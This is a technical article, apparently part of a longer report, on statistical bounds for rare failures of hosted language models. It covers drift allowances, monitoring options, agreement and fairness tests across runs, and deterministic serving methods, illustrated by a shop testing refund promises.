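The provider can swap the weights, reroute traffic or react to the shop's own requests during the test. These actions change only later values of qᵢ, which the bound allows for. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) targets the same average and points out that the setup requires neither independence nor a common mean.

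The result is true but uninformative under greedy decoding if the history includes the serving state. Every qᵢ is then either 0 or 1, so q̄ equals the observed failure rate, and the interval adds no information beyond the failure count.

### A clean record under changing rates

The zero-failure bound covers the average failure rate when independent runs have a fixed sequence of different failure probabilities. The chance of a clean record is the product of the runs' success probabilities, and for a given average, that product is largest when the probabilities are equal. Over two runs, for example, failure rates of 0 and 0.2 give a clean record 80% of the time, while two rates of 0.1 give one 81% of the time. So 2,995 clean answers still support a bound of 0.001 on the average rate.

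The same is nearly true of the Clopper–Pearson interval, even though its derivation assumes equal rates. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, prove that at 95% confidence its one-sided upper limit stays valid for the average rate unless all but one of the runs fail. The one-sided lower limit is slightly too high when exactly one run fails, an exception missed in several earlier papers. This reduces the guaranteed confidence only from 95% to about 94.9%, and the usual two-sided interval keeps its full guarantee.

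Mattner and Tasto's results require independent runs, but the zero-failure bound also holds when the failure rates qᵢ depend on the history. The proof uses a running total that starts at 1, is divided by 1 − qᵢ after each clean answer, and becomes 0 after a failure. Its expected value never grows, because the chance of a clean answer, 1 − qᵢ, offsets the division. By Ville's inequality, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After n clean answers it is at least (1 − q̄)⁻ⁿ, where q̄ is the average of the qᵢ, and this is 20 or more whenever q̄ ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/n). So the shop has at most a 5% chance of seeing a clean record while the average for its test is above the bound. This holds for every n at once, so the shop can extend a clean test without a penalty.

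### Why correlated runs needed a wider interval

These results bound a different quantity from the earlier calculation, so they do not contradict its finding that correlated runs are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For dependent trials, Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, distinguish the average over the trials of the one experiment that took place from the average that is also taken over repetitions of the whole experiment.

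The provider with a faulty replica sends that replica 16% of its traffic. When sticky routing kept the whole test on one replica, the shop wrongly claimed a long-run rate below 0.001 in 84% of tests. The same claim is almost never wrong if it covers only the shop's own session, because a healthy replica gave every answer in those 84% of tests.

If p is the long-run rate, the total error has two parts:

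p̂ − p = (p̂ − q̄) + (q̄ − p)

The first part is sampling error within the test, which more runs reduce whatever the correlation. The second is the difference between the test period and the long run, which only more varied serving conditions reduce. For 3,000 runs in bursts of 50 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect of 5.9 splits into 0.9 for the first part and 5 for the second, so nearly all the extra width comes from generalising beyond the test.

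### An allowance for drift

A bound on q̄ covers only the test period, but the shop's customers will use the model afterwards. Let P̄ be the average distribution of answers during the test and Q the distribution tomorrow. If the total variation distance between them is at most Δ, no event can be more than Δ more likely under Q than under P̄. Therefore

Q(refund promise) ≤ P̄(refund promise) + Δ

With a bound of 0.001 and Δ = 0.002, the shop can claim only that tomorrow's rate is below 0.003. The 95% confidence applies to the 0.001 bound, while Δ is an assumption.

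Extra testing can compensate for a small allowance. With Δ = 0.0005, the shop would need 5,990 clean answers instead of 2,995 to bring the test-period bound down to 0.0005. With Δ = 0.001 or more, no number of tests can bring the total down to 0.001.

Real faults can need much larger allowances. If a share w of requests reaches a changed version, the distance is at most w, however badly that version behaves. For the routing fault that affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, the total is about 0.009, rising to about 0.16 in the worst hour, when the share was 16%. Without knowing how often the misrouted answers were bad, the shop could not have claimed a smaller total.

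Measuring Δ by comparing new answers with old ones can take far more answers than the original test. Suppose the shop wants to estimate the change in the probability of just one event, such as an answer longer than 100 words, to within 0.002. It could do this by estimating the event's probability in each period to within 0.001. If that probability is near 50%, Hoeffding's bound gives a sample size of about 2.2 million answers from each period.

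The shop also can't collect more answers from a test period that has ended. Legay and Delahaye discuss systems for which the tester has recorded runs but can't generate more. A withdrawn model is such a system. The shop's 2,995 saved answers determine the old probability only to within about 0.025, more than ten times the allowance.

Total variation distance is harder still because it covers every possible event. If no text appears more than once across the two samples, checking only for matching texts cannot distinguish identical distributions from distributions with no answers in common.

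If the shop considers only whether an answer promises a refund, Δ reduces to the change in the failure rate. But measuring that change requires testing the new model for refund promises, which makes the allowance unnecessary, because 998 clean answers from the new model would show directly that its rate is below 0.003.

A change detector that raises no alarm doesn't establish Δ either, because it may have missed the change. Richter and colleagues propose their test for cases such as a regulator that certifies a model and later checks it through an API. Their measure of distance is always smaller than the total variation distance between the same two sets of scores, so a change can stay within a tolerance of 0.002 on their measure and still exceed Δ = 0.002.

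Justifying a small Δ therefore requires knowledge of the system. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can fix the weights and measure how much the serving state affects the token probabilities. A customer of a hosted model has to rely on the provider's promises, which often don't cover the whole serving system.

### Keeping the bound up to date

The alternative is to keep collecting evidence. The main options rest on different assumptions:

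| Method | Assumption | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence | None about drift, but the bound covers the average since the start | About 25% more runs for the same margin |
| Moving window | The rate barely changes within a window | A full test in every window |
| Retesting on a schedule | Nothing important changes between tests | A full test each time, and possible failures until the next one |
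| Retesting after an alarm | The monitor detects every change that matters | Continuous monitoring, and a full test after each alarm |
| Worst-case range | The tester can list the serving states and hold each one fixed | A full test in every state |
| Checking live answers | The checker is reliable | Checks for as long as the model is in use |

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The shop can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop early without invalidating the guarantee. The classic construction, by the statistician Herbert Robbins, can be tuned to make the interval as narrow as possible at a chosen sample size. When tuned for 18,445 runs, it gives a margin of error of 0.0112 at that size, compared with 0.01 from Hoeffding's bound. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about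 23,000 runs.

That margin allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, but an outcome with probability 0.001 has a variance about 250 times smaller. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a formula that adapts to the variance in the data and still tracks an average that drifts. They report finding no tighter explicit formula for this task at sample sizes up to about a million.

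Some confidence sequences don't allow drift, so the shop has to check which average a method covers. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) permits dependent observations but assumes a constant conditional mean, and it explicitly makes no claim about the average of a varying mean. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) covers a varying mean, but its guarantee is only approximate for finite samples.

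Even a valid confidence sequence can hide a recent change in the failure rate. If the rate is 0.0005 for nine weeks and 0.005 in the tenth, the average over equal weekly samples is 0.00095. This is within the shop's limit of 0.001, although the current rate is five times that limit.

A moving window discards old runs so that the average stays closer to the current rate. If the rate rises steadily by 0.0001 a week, the average over a one-week window is only 0.00005 below the current rate. But after a sudden change, the window mixes old and new runs until the old ones have dropped out.

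Each window also brings a new chance of error. If the shop wants at most a 5% chance of any false pass in 52 separate weekly tests, it can allow each test about 0.1%, which raises the number of clean answers needed each week from 2,995 to 6,944. The shop should choose the window length in advance, because otherwise it could pick whichever length gives the best result.

Retesting once a month is much cheaper, but a fault that starts just after one test can go undetected for a month, and a shorter fault may never be detected. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues detected changes on mostly cheap endpoints, an endpoint has about an 18% chance of changing at least once in 30 days. Retesting after an alarm shortens the delay only for changes that the monitor detects. With either method, the shop has to count failed attempts, because repeating every failed test once and reporting only the pass nearly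 doubles the chance of a false pass.

A worst-case range is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on how often each serving state occurs. The tester fixes the provider's unresolved choices and tests each combination. For a provider with six regions that the shop can address separately, this takes 6 × 2,995 = 17,970 clean answers. The shop doesn't need a stricter error level for each region if it passes the model only when all six are clean, because a bad region would still have to produce 2,995 clean answers. But most customers can't select a replica or a batch, and testing each state separately misses changes of state during an answer.

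The last option is to check the answers that customers receive. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) does not assume that the distribution of queries stays the same. Its system uses cheap automatic verifiers to accept or reject most answers and sends uncertain ones to an expensive but reliable judge. It also sends the judge a small random share of the answers that a verifier has confidently accepted or rejected, since it could not otherwise detect that a verifier had become too lenient. It uses the judge's verdicts to adjust the thresholds for acceptance and rejection.

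For the shop, this could mean having a reviewer read a random 1% of live answers. After 299,500 answers, the reviewer would have read 2,995, drawn from the same times, accounts and serving states as the rest. This removes any difference between test conditions and real use. But the shop would learn about failures only after customers had received them, and each failure the reviewer found would represent about 100 among all the answers.

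### What published certificates assume

Some published guarantees for language models apply the i.i.d. assumption to the inputs, which the tester controls. *Lumos* assumes i.i.d. prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states, as a numbered assumption, that its labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests are i.i.d. Its certificate is a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share of attacks that a language-model judge misses. Even if the examples meet this assumption, the certificate can be outdated the next day if the judge's provider changes the model.

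Other guarantees make the same assumption about repeated runs, and the server can break it. The main theorem of *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, limits the chance of passing an agent whose success rate is below the threshold. Its proof assumes the trials are i.i.d., but shared memory or a changing database could easily violate that. The proof uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, but in practice the method uses the Wilson interval, an approximation with similar coverage.

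The assumption matters most when the claimed error is tiny. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) samples 100 programs and accepts a candidate only if a large enough share of them behave as it does. It bounds the probability of accepting a low-confidence program at about one in a million. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the true share is 25%. With independent samples, the bound is about 6 in 10 million. If a cache returned the first sampled program all 100 times, the chance of a false acceptance would be 25%.

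Nazeri and colleagues partly avoid sampling error. Besides the Clopper–Pearson interval, they compute a lower limit on the probability of harm by searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities. This limit doesn't depend on independent runs, but it applies to a model with fixed parameters, and the search needs access to the model's internal values. For a later version within distance Δ of that model, the limit falls by Δ, or to zero if it was smaller than Δ.

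The most explicit statement comes from *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), in which Braun, Grebe and colleagues try to detect students who copy homework answers from AI assistants. They subtly alter the images in multiple-choice questions so that an assistant tends to give a particular wrong answer, then look for students who give the same wrong answers. To estimate the probability that an assistant gives the intended wrong answer, they send it each question 30 times. If it gives that answer every time, the lower limit on the probability is 0.905.

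Braun and colleagues write that this calibration "assumes independent calls from a stationary endpoint". They define an endpoint by its exact model version, prompt, decoding policy, tokenizer behaviour, preprocessing and relevant API settings, and they repeat the calibration whenever any of these changes. If the tester looks at the results repeatedly, they require an error budget or a confidence sequence. They also keep the final 30 calls separate from those used to select questions, because otherwise lucky results could influence the selection.

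These rules work only for changes that the tester knows about, and the definition leaves out load, routing and hardware. The calibration itself, however, does not need the stationarity they assume. By Mattner and Tasto's result, the calibration's lower limit remains valid for the average over the 30 calls even if the endpoint changes between calls, provided the calls are independent. Stationarity is needed later, when students use the assistant days or weeks after the calibration.

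A change in the assistant would also affect only one of their two error rates. They estimate that their method flags at least 95% of students who copy throughout and fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. A new model behind the endpoint could make the method miss many more students who copy, but it wouldn't change how honest students answer, so it wouldn't raise the rate at which they are flagged. Their test on GPT-5.4, for which they had not designed the questions, suggests how many copiers could be missed. To still catch 95% of students copying from that model, they would have had to flag about 26% of honest students.

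*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) avoids most of these problems by making narrower claims. Each certificate covers one host, one instance and one task. The researchers fixed the seeds before the run, processed every input separately and carried no cache between inputs. With 299 inputs, a flawless run gives a lower limit of 0.990031 on the pass rate, and a single failure reduces it to 0.984. They also repeated one certification on fresh instances, once with 299 inputs and once with 473, which is enough to reach 0.99 even with one failure. These repeats give some evidence about machines that the original certificate doesn't cover.

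### A statement for the refund test

A customer of a hosted model can't control as much, but can be equally specific. The shop should decide the number of calls, their timing and the scoring rules before the test, and report the result whatever it is. The expiry date is a judgement, since no calculation shows how long a provider will leave its system alone. An earlier date means more tests but shortens the time for which an unnoticed change can matter. For an invented snapshot, the statement could read:

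> From September 14 to 20, 2026, we sent our refund prompt 2,995 times to the snapshot example-model-2026-08-01. We used the same system prompt, account and European endpoint as our customer chat, with a temperature of 1.0, no truncation and a limit of 500 tokens. We fixed the number of calls in advance and drew their times at random from the times of customers' messages the week before. Each call was a separate session with a new seed, and we had turned off our cache of complete answers. The model name and configuration code in the responses didn't change. Two employees read every answer and found no promise of an unauthorised refund. If the average probability of such a promise over these calls had been 0.001 or more, we would have had at most a 5% chance of finding none. The result applies to that week's customer requests only if they met a similar mix of serving conditions, and it doesn't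 cover other prompts, settings, regions or products. For later answers we assume a drift of at most 0.002, which we have not tested. This raises the bound to 0.003, so we have not shown that the model will stay within our limit of 0.001. The result expires on October 20, 2026, or earlier if we change the prompt or settings, the model name or configuration code changes, our monitor raises an alarm, or the provider reports a fault that affects this model.

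## What goes wrong when a property compares two or more runs?

The refund requirement concerns one answer at a time, so when test runs share a serving state, the shop's estimate of the refund rate becomes less reliable but the rate itself stays the same. But the true value of a hyperproperty, which compares runs, can depend on whether those runs shared a state, so a tester who pairs runs incorrectly gets a wrong estimate however much data they collect.

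### How often do two answers agree?

Suppose the shop wants two customers who ask the same question to get the same answer. Let q_b(y) be the probability of answer y in serving state b, and assume that two runs are independent once their states are fixed. Two runs in state b both give answer y with probability q_b(y)². If the two runs always share a state, averaging over the states gives

P(agree, shared state) = E[ Σ_y q_B(y)² ]

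If each run instead draws its own state independently, it gives answer y with the average probability q̄(y) = E[q_B(y)], and

P(agree, separate states) = Σ_y q̄(y)²

For each answer, the first expression contains the mean of a square and the second the square of a mean. The difference between those is the variance, so the gap between the two agreement rates is

Σ_y Var(q_B(y))

Runs that share a state therefore agree at least as often as runs that don't. The two rates are equal only if each answer has the same probability in every state.

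The gap is largest at temperature zero. Suppose the model answers "yes" in one state and "no" in another, and the two states are equally common. Two runs that share a state always agree, while two runs with separately drawn states agree only when they draw the same one, which happens half the time. The gap is therefore 0.5, which is the sum of the variances of the two answers' probabilities across states (0.25 each). Counting single answers would not reveal the gap, because half of them are "yes" in both cases.

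The gap is usually small at higher temperatures. If the model outputs "yes" 60% of the time in one state and 40% in the other, two runs agree 52% of the time in a shared state and 50% in separate ones.

Rare failures are an exception if the shop relies on two runs as a safeguard, for example by paying a refund only when both approve it. The faulty replica gets 16% of the traffic and wrongly promises refunds in 1% of its answers. If the two runs go to independently chosen replicas, both make the mistake with probability 0.0016², or about 2.6 in a million. If sticky routing sends both to the same replica, the probability is 0.16 × 0.01², or 16 in a million. The safeguard then fails about six times as often as the single-run failure rate would suggest.

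### Which agreement rate does the shop need?

Two customers who write on different days usually get separate serving states, while one customer who repeats a question after a few seconds probably gets much the same state twice. A test that sends all its repeats in one burst measures the case of the single customer, even if the shop is worried about customers who write on different days.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* that many countries treat giving customers different answers to the same question as deception or discrimination. They put each question to a model ten times and called the model consistent on that question if at least nine answers matched. Llama-3-8B-instruct was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3 but only 50% at 1.0. Its accuracy fell much less, from 64.5% to 61.6%, so a test that scored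 one answer per question would have missed most of the change. Over the same temperature increase, Llama-3.3-70B's consistency fell only from 98% to 94%.

Pinhanez and colleagues ran open models on their own infrastructure because commercial services may have undisclosed caches. A cache of whole answers would make any model look perfectly consistent, and a shared serving state can do the same. In the "yes" and "no" example, ten calls in one burst all match because they share a state. If each call draws its own state, the chance that at least nine of the ten match is 22/1,024, about 2%.

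The shop can estimate both agreement rates from one test that sends its calls in bursts. The agreement rate among pairs within a burst approximates the shared-state rate, and the rate among pairs from different bursts gives the separate-state rate. The number of pairs overstates the evidence, because 60 bursts of 50 calls contain 73,500 pairs within bursts, but all the information about how serving states differ comes from just 60 bursts.

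### Group A on Monday, group B on Friday

The shop's fairness requirement is that it should refuse two groups of customers equally often. Individual answers don't have to match, but both refusal rates have to come from the same model under the same conditions.

Suppose the shop tests group A on Monday and group B on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday. If the model refuses each group 30% of the time before the update and 36% after it, the test shows 30% for A and 36% for B. With 2,000 answers per group, this difference is about four standard errors, so it looks like clear discrimination, and more answers would make this false result look more certain.

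The same update can also hide discrimination. If the model refuses A 30% of the time and B 24% before the update, and the update adds six points to both, then testing A before the update and B after it gives 30% for each group.

The remedy is to mix the two groups' calls in random order over the whole week, so that about half of each group's calls come before the update. The table compares the two designs for four possible updates:

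| Before the update (A, B) | After the update (A, B) | Monday and Friday (A, B) | Interleaved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30% | 36%, 36% | 30%, 36% | 33%, 33% |
| 30%, 24% | 36%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 33%, 27% |
| 30%, 30% | 30%, 36% | 30%, 36% | 30%, 33% |
| 33%, 27% | 27%, 33% | 33%, 33% | 30%, 30% |

In the first two rows, the update affects both groups equally, and interleaving gives the correct difference. A random order won't put exactly half of each group's calls before the update, but with 2,000 calls per group this typically shifts the difference by only about 0.1 points, against a standard error of 1.5. Sending the calls in pairs, one from each group, removes nearly all of this imbalance. A coin toss should decide which call in each pair goes first, because if group A's always did, they might fill the prefix cache and group B's calls would use it.

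Interleaving is useful even without an update. Suppose the refusal rate for both groups is 24% in half of all sessions and 36% in the others, depending on the load. If the shop uses 20 sessions of 100 calls for group A and another 20 for group B, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 2.4 points. If it splits each of the 40 sessions evenly between the groups, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. Calls in the same session are still correlated, which makes a single failure rate harder to estimate, but the session's effect cancels when the groups are compared.

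### When interleaving fails

In the last two rows of the table, the update affects one group more than the other. Interleaving then gives the average difference over the week, which may not match the true difference on any day. In the third row, the average is three points, but the true difference was zero before the update and six points after it. In the fourth row, the model refuses A more often before the update and B more often after it, and the average difference is zero.

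The shop can look for this by calculating the difference separately before and after any change in the saved version fields. If half the calls fall in each period, the change in the difference has twice the standard error of the overall difference, so detecting a six-point change takes about four times as many answers as detecting a constant six-point difference.

Whether an update treats the groups alike can also depend on the measure. If it doubles the two groups' refusal rates from 10% and 5% to 20% and 10%, the ratio stays at 2 but the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 10. The shop should choose one measure before the test.

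Interleaving also doesn't help if the serving state depends on the prompt, as it can with OpenAI's routing by first tokens. If a customer's name comes near the start, the prompts for two names may go to different machines no matter when they are sent. A faulty machine would then produce a difference that customers experience, but the model's response to their names wouldn't be the cause. Testing many names per group would spread both groups over more machines.

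### Pairing runs by seed

Where the endpoint accepts a seed, the shop could also give both runs in a pair the same one. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use this method to compare different models on the same prompt, and the same algebra applies to one model with two prompts. Let X_A and X_B equal 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Then

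Var(X_A − X_B) = Var(X_A) + Var(X_B) − 2·Cov(X_A, X_B)

A shared seed leaves the average difference unchanged, because each run on its own has the same distribution as before. If the shared seed makes the two outcomes positively correlated, it reduces the variance of the difference, and the shop needs fewer answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They proved the reduction only for one-token answers, and only when there are two possible answers or the models are sufficiently similar.

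Suppose a single token determines the outcome in the shop's case, and the model refuses A if the random number used to sample that token is below 0.30 and B if it is below 0.36. If both runs use the same number, their outcomes differ only when it falls between those two values. Sharing the number doesn't change the six-percentage-point difference in refusal rates, but it cuts the number of pairs needed to estimate that difference with a given precision to about an eighth.

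However, a shared seed also raises the share of pairs whose decisions match, from about 56% (0.30 × 0.36 + 0.70 × 0.64) with separate seeds to 94%. Real customers don't share seeds, so 56% is the right figure for a requirement that two customers get the same decision. The shop can still use shared seeds to compare refusal rates.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues found the same dependence when a judge picks the better of two models' answers. Even with unlimited samples, the win rates can differ between shared and separate seeds, and so can the ranking of three or more models. They suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing comparisons may therefore not be genuine. But someone choosing between two services will get separately sampled answers from them, so the win rate with separate seeds is the one that applies to them.

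### What do the formal methods assume?

Logics for probabilistic hyperproperties specify by definition how runs are paired. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour treat several runs as independent copies of one Markov chain. Their information-security example shows why using the same chain matters. A program has two threads. The first counts a secret number h down to zero and then sets a public output to 2, while the second sets the output to 1. At each step, a scheduler picks one of the unfinished threads with equal probability.

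The final output is 1 only if the second thread runs last. The probability of this is 1/4 if h is 0 and 1/4,096 if h is 5, so the output reveals something about the secret. The security requirement has the same form as the shop's fairness requirement, with the secret in place of the customer's name.

Suppose a tester runs the program with h = 0 in two sessions, and in the second session the scheduler picks the first thread two times out of three. The probability that the output is 1 rises from 0.25 to (2/3)² ≈ 0.44, although the secret hasn't changed. The logic excludes this error because both runs share the same chain, which includes the scheduler's probabilities. On a language model server, load and routing take the place of the scheduler, and nothing keeps their probabilities the same for both runs.

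The sampling procedures make the same assumptions. To estimate a joint property of two runs, *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* repeatedly draws both from their starting states, and requires independence between pairs and between the two runs in each pair. When it compares two probabilities, it multiplies the likelihoods of the two counts. This requires the counts to be independent, so its error guarantee doesn't cover runs that share a seed. Das and Prabhakar needed fewer samples with a Bayesian test, but they also assume independent executions.

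*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) uses a model closer to a language model server. Each run is a fixed function of an initial state, a given input and parameters drawn from a probability distribution. In large simulated queueing networks, the method needed only a few hundred samples to bound the 99th percentile of a fairness measure with 99% confidence.

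Wang and colleagues point out that the distinction between inputs and parameters is mathematical, not physical, so a tester can treat an uncertain quantity as either. Neither choice is easy for the shop to justify. It has to know that the serving state was the same for both groups if it treats that state as an input, or assume that the state follows one distribution throughout the test if it treats it as a parameter.

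### Why can't a customer restart the server?

Some comparisons require the second run to match the first in some respect. When the tester can't control the system's internal state, *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) uses rejection sampling, in which the tester keeps drawing runs and discards those that don't match. If 1 run in 100 matches, each usable run takes about 100 draws. If the system can save its state, the tester can load the required state without rejecting any runs.

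The shared-state agreement rate is a comparison of this kind, because the second run must have the same serving state as the first. A customer of a hosted model can't use either method, because they can't load a serving state or see which runs to reject.

A customer can repeat a request with the same conversation and settings, and sometimes the same seed, but cannot reproduce the other customers' requests that the server was handling at the time. Sending the two requests at the same moment would make their serving states more similar, but the server may still assign them to different replicas or different positions in a batch.

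Ahmadian and Torfah restrict comparisons to runs that begin at the system's initial states or after a fixed prefix, so that their method works on black boxes. For a language model, this fixes the starting text of both runs but not the serving state. They also assume that the sampled runs are independent and identically distributed, and they use Hoeffding's inequality to set the sample size for averages.

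Their logic can also express worst-case comparisons, such as the largest difference in refusal rates between any two names. These are especially sensitive to noise. If the shop tested 100 names with 1,000 answers each, and the model refused every name exactly 30% of the time, the largest difference between two estimated rates would still average about seven percentage points. If the shop tested the names one after another, any drift during the test would add to that difference. Ahmadian and Torfah divide the permitted error among the parts of such a formula and estimate maxima with extreme value theory, but they can't fix the sample size for a maximum in advance.

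The shop can't require identical serving states, so it could base its consistency requirement on something it controls. For example, it could require that two requests sent within a second of each other get the same decision at least 95% of the time, and set a separate limit for requests sent on different days. It can test both limits with ordinary calls, and customers can experience both situations.

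## Can serving be made deterministic, and what would that settle?

Engineers can make a server return the same answer whatever else it is processing, as long as the model, hardware and software stay the same. Several systems already do this for open-weight models, with reported latency ranging from a few per cent above normal to several times normal. Such a server removes the dependence that shared serving states create between the shop's runs, but it doesn't stop the provider from changing the model.

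### A property of two runs

In the notation of the earlier equation for a served model, Xin and colleagues call the model batch-invariant if

F(x, s; M, D, C; B) = F(x, s; M, D, C; B′)

for every pair of serving states B and B′. This requirement compares two runs, so batch invariance is a hyperproperty. It has the same form as noninterference, a requirement from computer security that changing a secret input must never change what an outsider can observe. Here the other customers' requests are the secret. If the server is batch-invariant, the text of the shop's answers can't reveal anything about them.

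Two different answers to the same prompt and seed refute batch invariance, but matching answers can't prove it, because some untested pair of server states might still differ. Engineers therefore argue for invariance from how the server works and use tests as a check. Xin and colleagues ran a request in a reference batch and then again under 26 conditions, most of which changed its neighbours, its position or the amount of cached text. They compared every bit of the log probabilities of the first 16 tokens, a much stricter test than comparing text. With its standard settings, SGLang failed 9 of the 26 comparisons for Llama-3.1-70B and 5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

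A failure rate requires only that the distribution of answers over random seeds be the same in every serving state. Batch invariance is a stronger property that guarantees this, and it is easier to test because a single mismatch refutes it, while comparing two distributions takes large samples.

### Fixing the order of addition

The simplest way to make serving deterministic is to process each request alone. Gond and colleagues dismiss this for busy servers because it severely reduces throughput, the number of tokens a server generates per second.

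Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the three operations whose sums can change with the batch:

- **Normalisation**, which rescales a token's values: one core adds up all the values for a token, however many cores are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication**: the software uses one kernel configuration for every batch size.
- **Attention**: the software fixes the size of each part of the sum instead of the number of parts. It always cuts 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, whether the server is quiet or busy.

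The kernels also have to treat cached and new tokens alike, so the software writes the new tokens into the cache before it computes attention.

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, have built deterministic modes on the same principle. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a further problem with long prompts, which SGLang cuts into chunks. The standard rule fills each chunk, so where one customer's prompt is cut can depend on the length of the previous customer's prompt. The deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of a fixed size. In 50 trials with prompts that shared a 2,048-token opening, the standard mode gave 10 to 18 different outputs, depending on the attention software, and the deterministic mode gave one.

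### Keeping the faster kernels

Three newer systems try to avoid the delay that slow kernels cause. Two use a weaker property called position invariance, which means that moving a request within a batch of fixed size doesn't change its result. Most standard kernels already have this property, so the server only needs to control the batch size.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the normal way. After a fixed number of tokens, say 64, it processes them again in a single fixed-size pass to check them. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the server releases them to the customer. At the first mismatch, the server discards the remaining tokens, uses the second pass's token instead and continues from there. It also replaces the cached results with those from the second pass, because otherwise old rounding differences could affect later tokens.

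LLM-42's main advantage is that customers can ask for determinism on individual requests. In SGLang's deterministic mode, one request that needs determinism slows down every request in its batch. With 11 requests running and only one needing determinism, Gond and colleagues measured 415 tokens per second in SGLang's deterministic mode, 911 with LLM-42 and 931 without determinism.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant from the start. The system processes each prompt alone, so other requests cannot affect that stage. It then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Each request keeps its own random number generator when it moves to another place in the batch. Every token then matches, by the same induction as for two copies of a model with the same seed.

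They checked this on 32 prompts per model, generating at most eight tokens for each prompt, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The test was small, although it compared exact log probabilities. Eight tokens are too few to show errors that appear only late in a long answer.

Xin and colleagues' DETENT keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes the choice among them. It represents the selection rules as a graph and finds the smallest set of values that, when fixed, blocks every path from the batch to the choice of kernel. For the attention kernel on Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values, and fixing three of them is enough. An automatic search then picks the fastest permitted settings for the expected traffic.

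If the traffic changes, those settings can become slow. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long per token on long documents as settings tuned for those documents. The provider would then want to retune, but new settings can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the answers. A customer who relies on exact repeatability has to treat retuning as a change of version.

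### Making swaps rarer

Higher precision makes token swaps much less likely but doesn't rule them out. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how much batching changed the gap between the top two logits in a small model. The change stayed below 0.375 in 99.9% of cases in BF16 and below 0.000055 in FP32, so the two logits have to be roughly 7,000 times closer before FP32 rounding can swap the tokens. They estimate that FP32 needs about twice the memory and computation.

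Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast saves memory by storing most of the weights in BF16 and converting each table of weights to FP32 just before using it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but that answers still differed on up to 3.4% of problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a later version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, reports that accuracy with LayerCast was about as stable as in FP32 across different batch sizes and numbers of processors.

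Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the server. They added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = usual loss + λ · max(0, m − gap)

Here the gap is the difference between the top two logits, λ sets the penalty's strength, and m is twice the 99.9% figure measured for the model. The penalty pushes the two logits apart only where they are closer than m. On school mathematics problems, it cut swaps from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that changed with the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%.

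They conclude that the method "does not, and cannot, deliver determinism", because some near-ties always remain. They trained only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. The method also changes the weights, so the shop's trained model may promise refunds at a different rate and would need its own test.

### What does determinism cost?

The published costs are hard to compare because the tests used different models, processors and loads:

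| Method | Reported cost | Measured by | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order kernels in vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, one processor, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average | LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one H200 processor, 256 requests |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24% to 36% less throughput | Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 processors, 4,096 requests |
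| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard latency per token | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s, several loads |
| DETENT | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency per token | Xin and colleagues | The same |
| LLM-42 | 3% higher median latency if 2% of requests use it | Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 12 requests per second |
| CoRun | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's deterministic mode | Zhao and colleagues | Three large open models, up to 256 requests at once |

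The developers of each new system measured it themselves, and their choice of comparison can make the result look better. Zhao and colleagues' headline figure compares CoRun with a slow alternative. One decoding step for 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, 88.4 with vLLM's deterministic mode and 19.4 with standard vLLM, so CoRun took 1.7 times as long as standard vLLM. CoRun also wastes most of its work when few requests are active. With a single request, it was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode once it padded the batch to more than 64 places.

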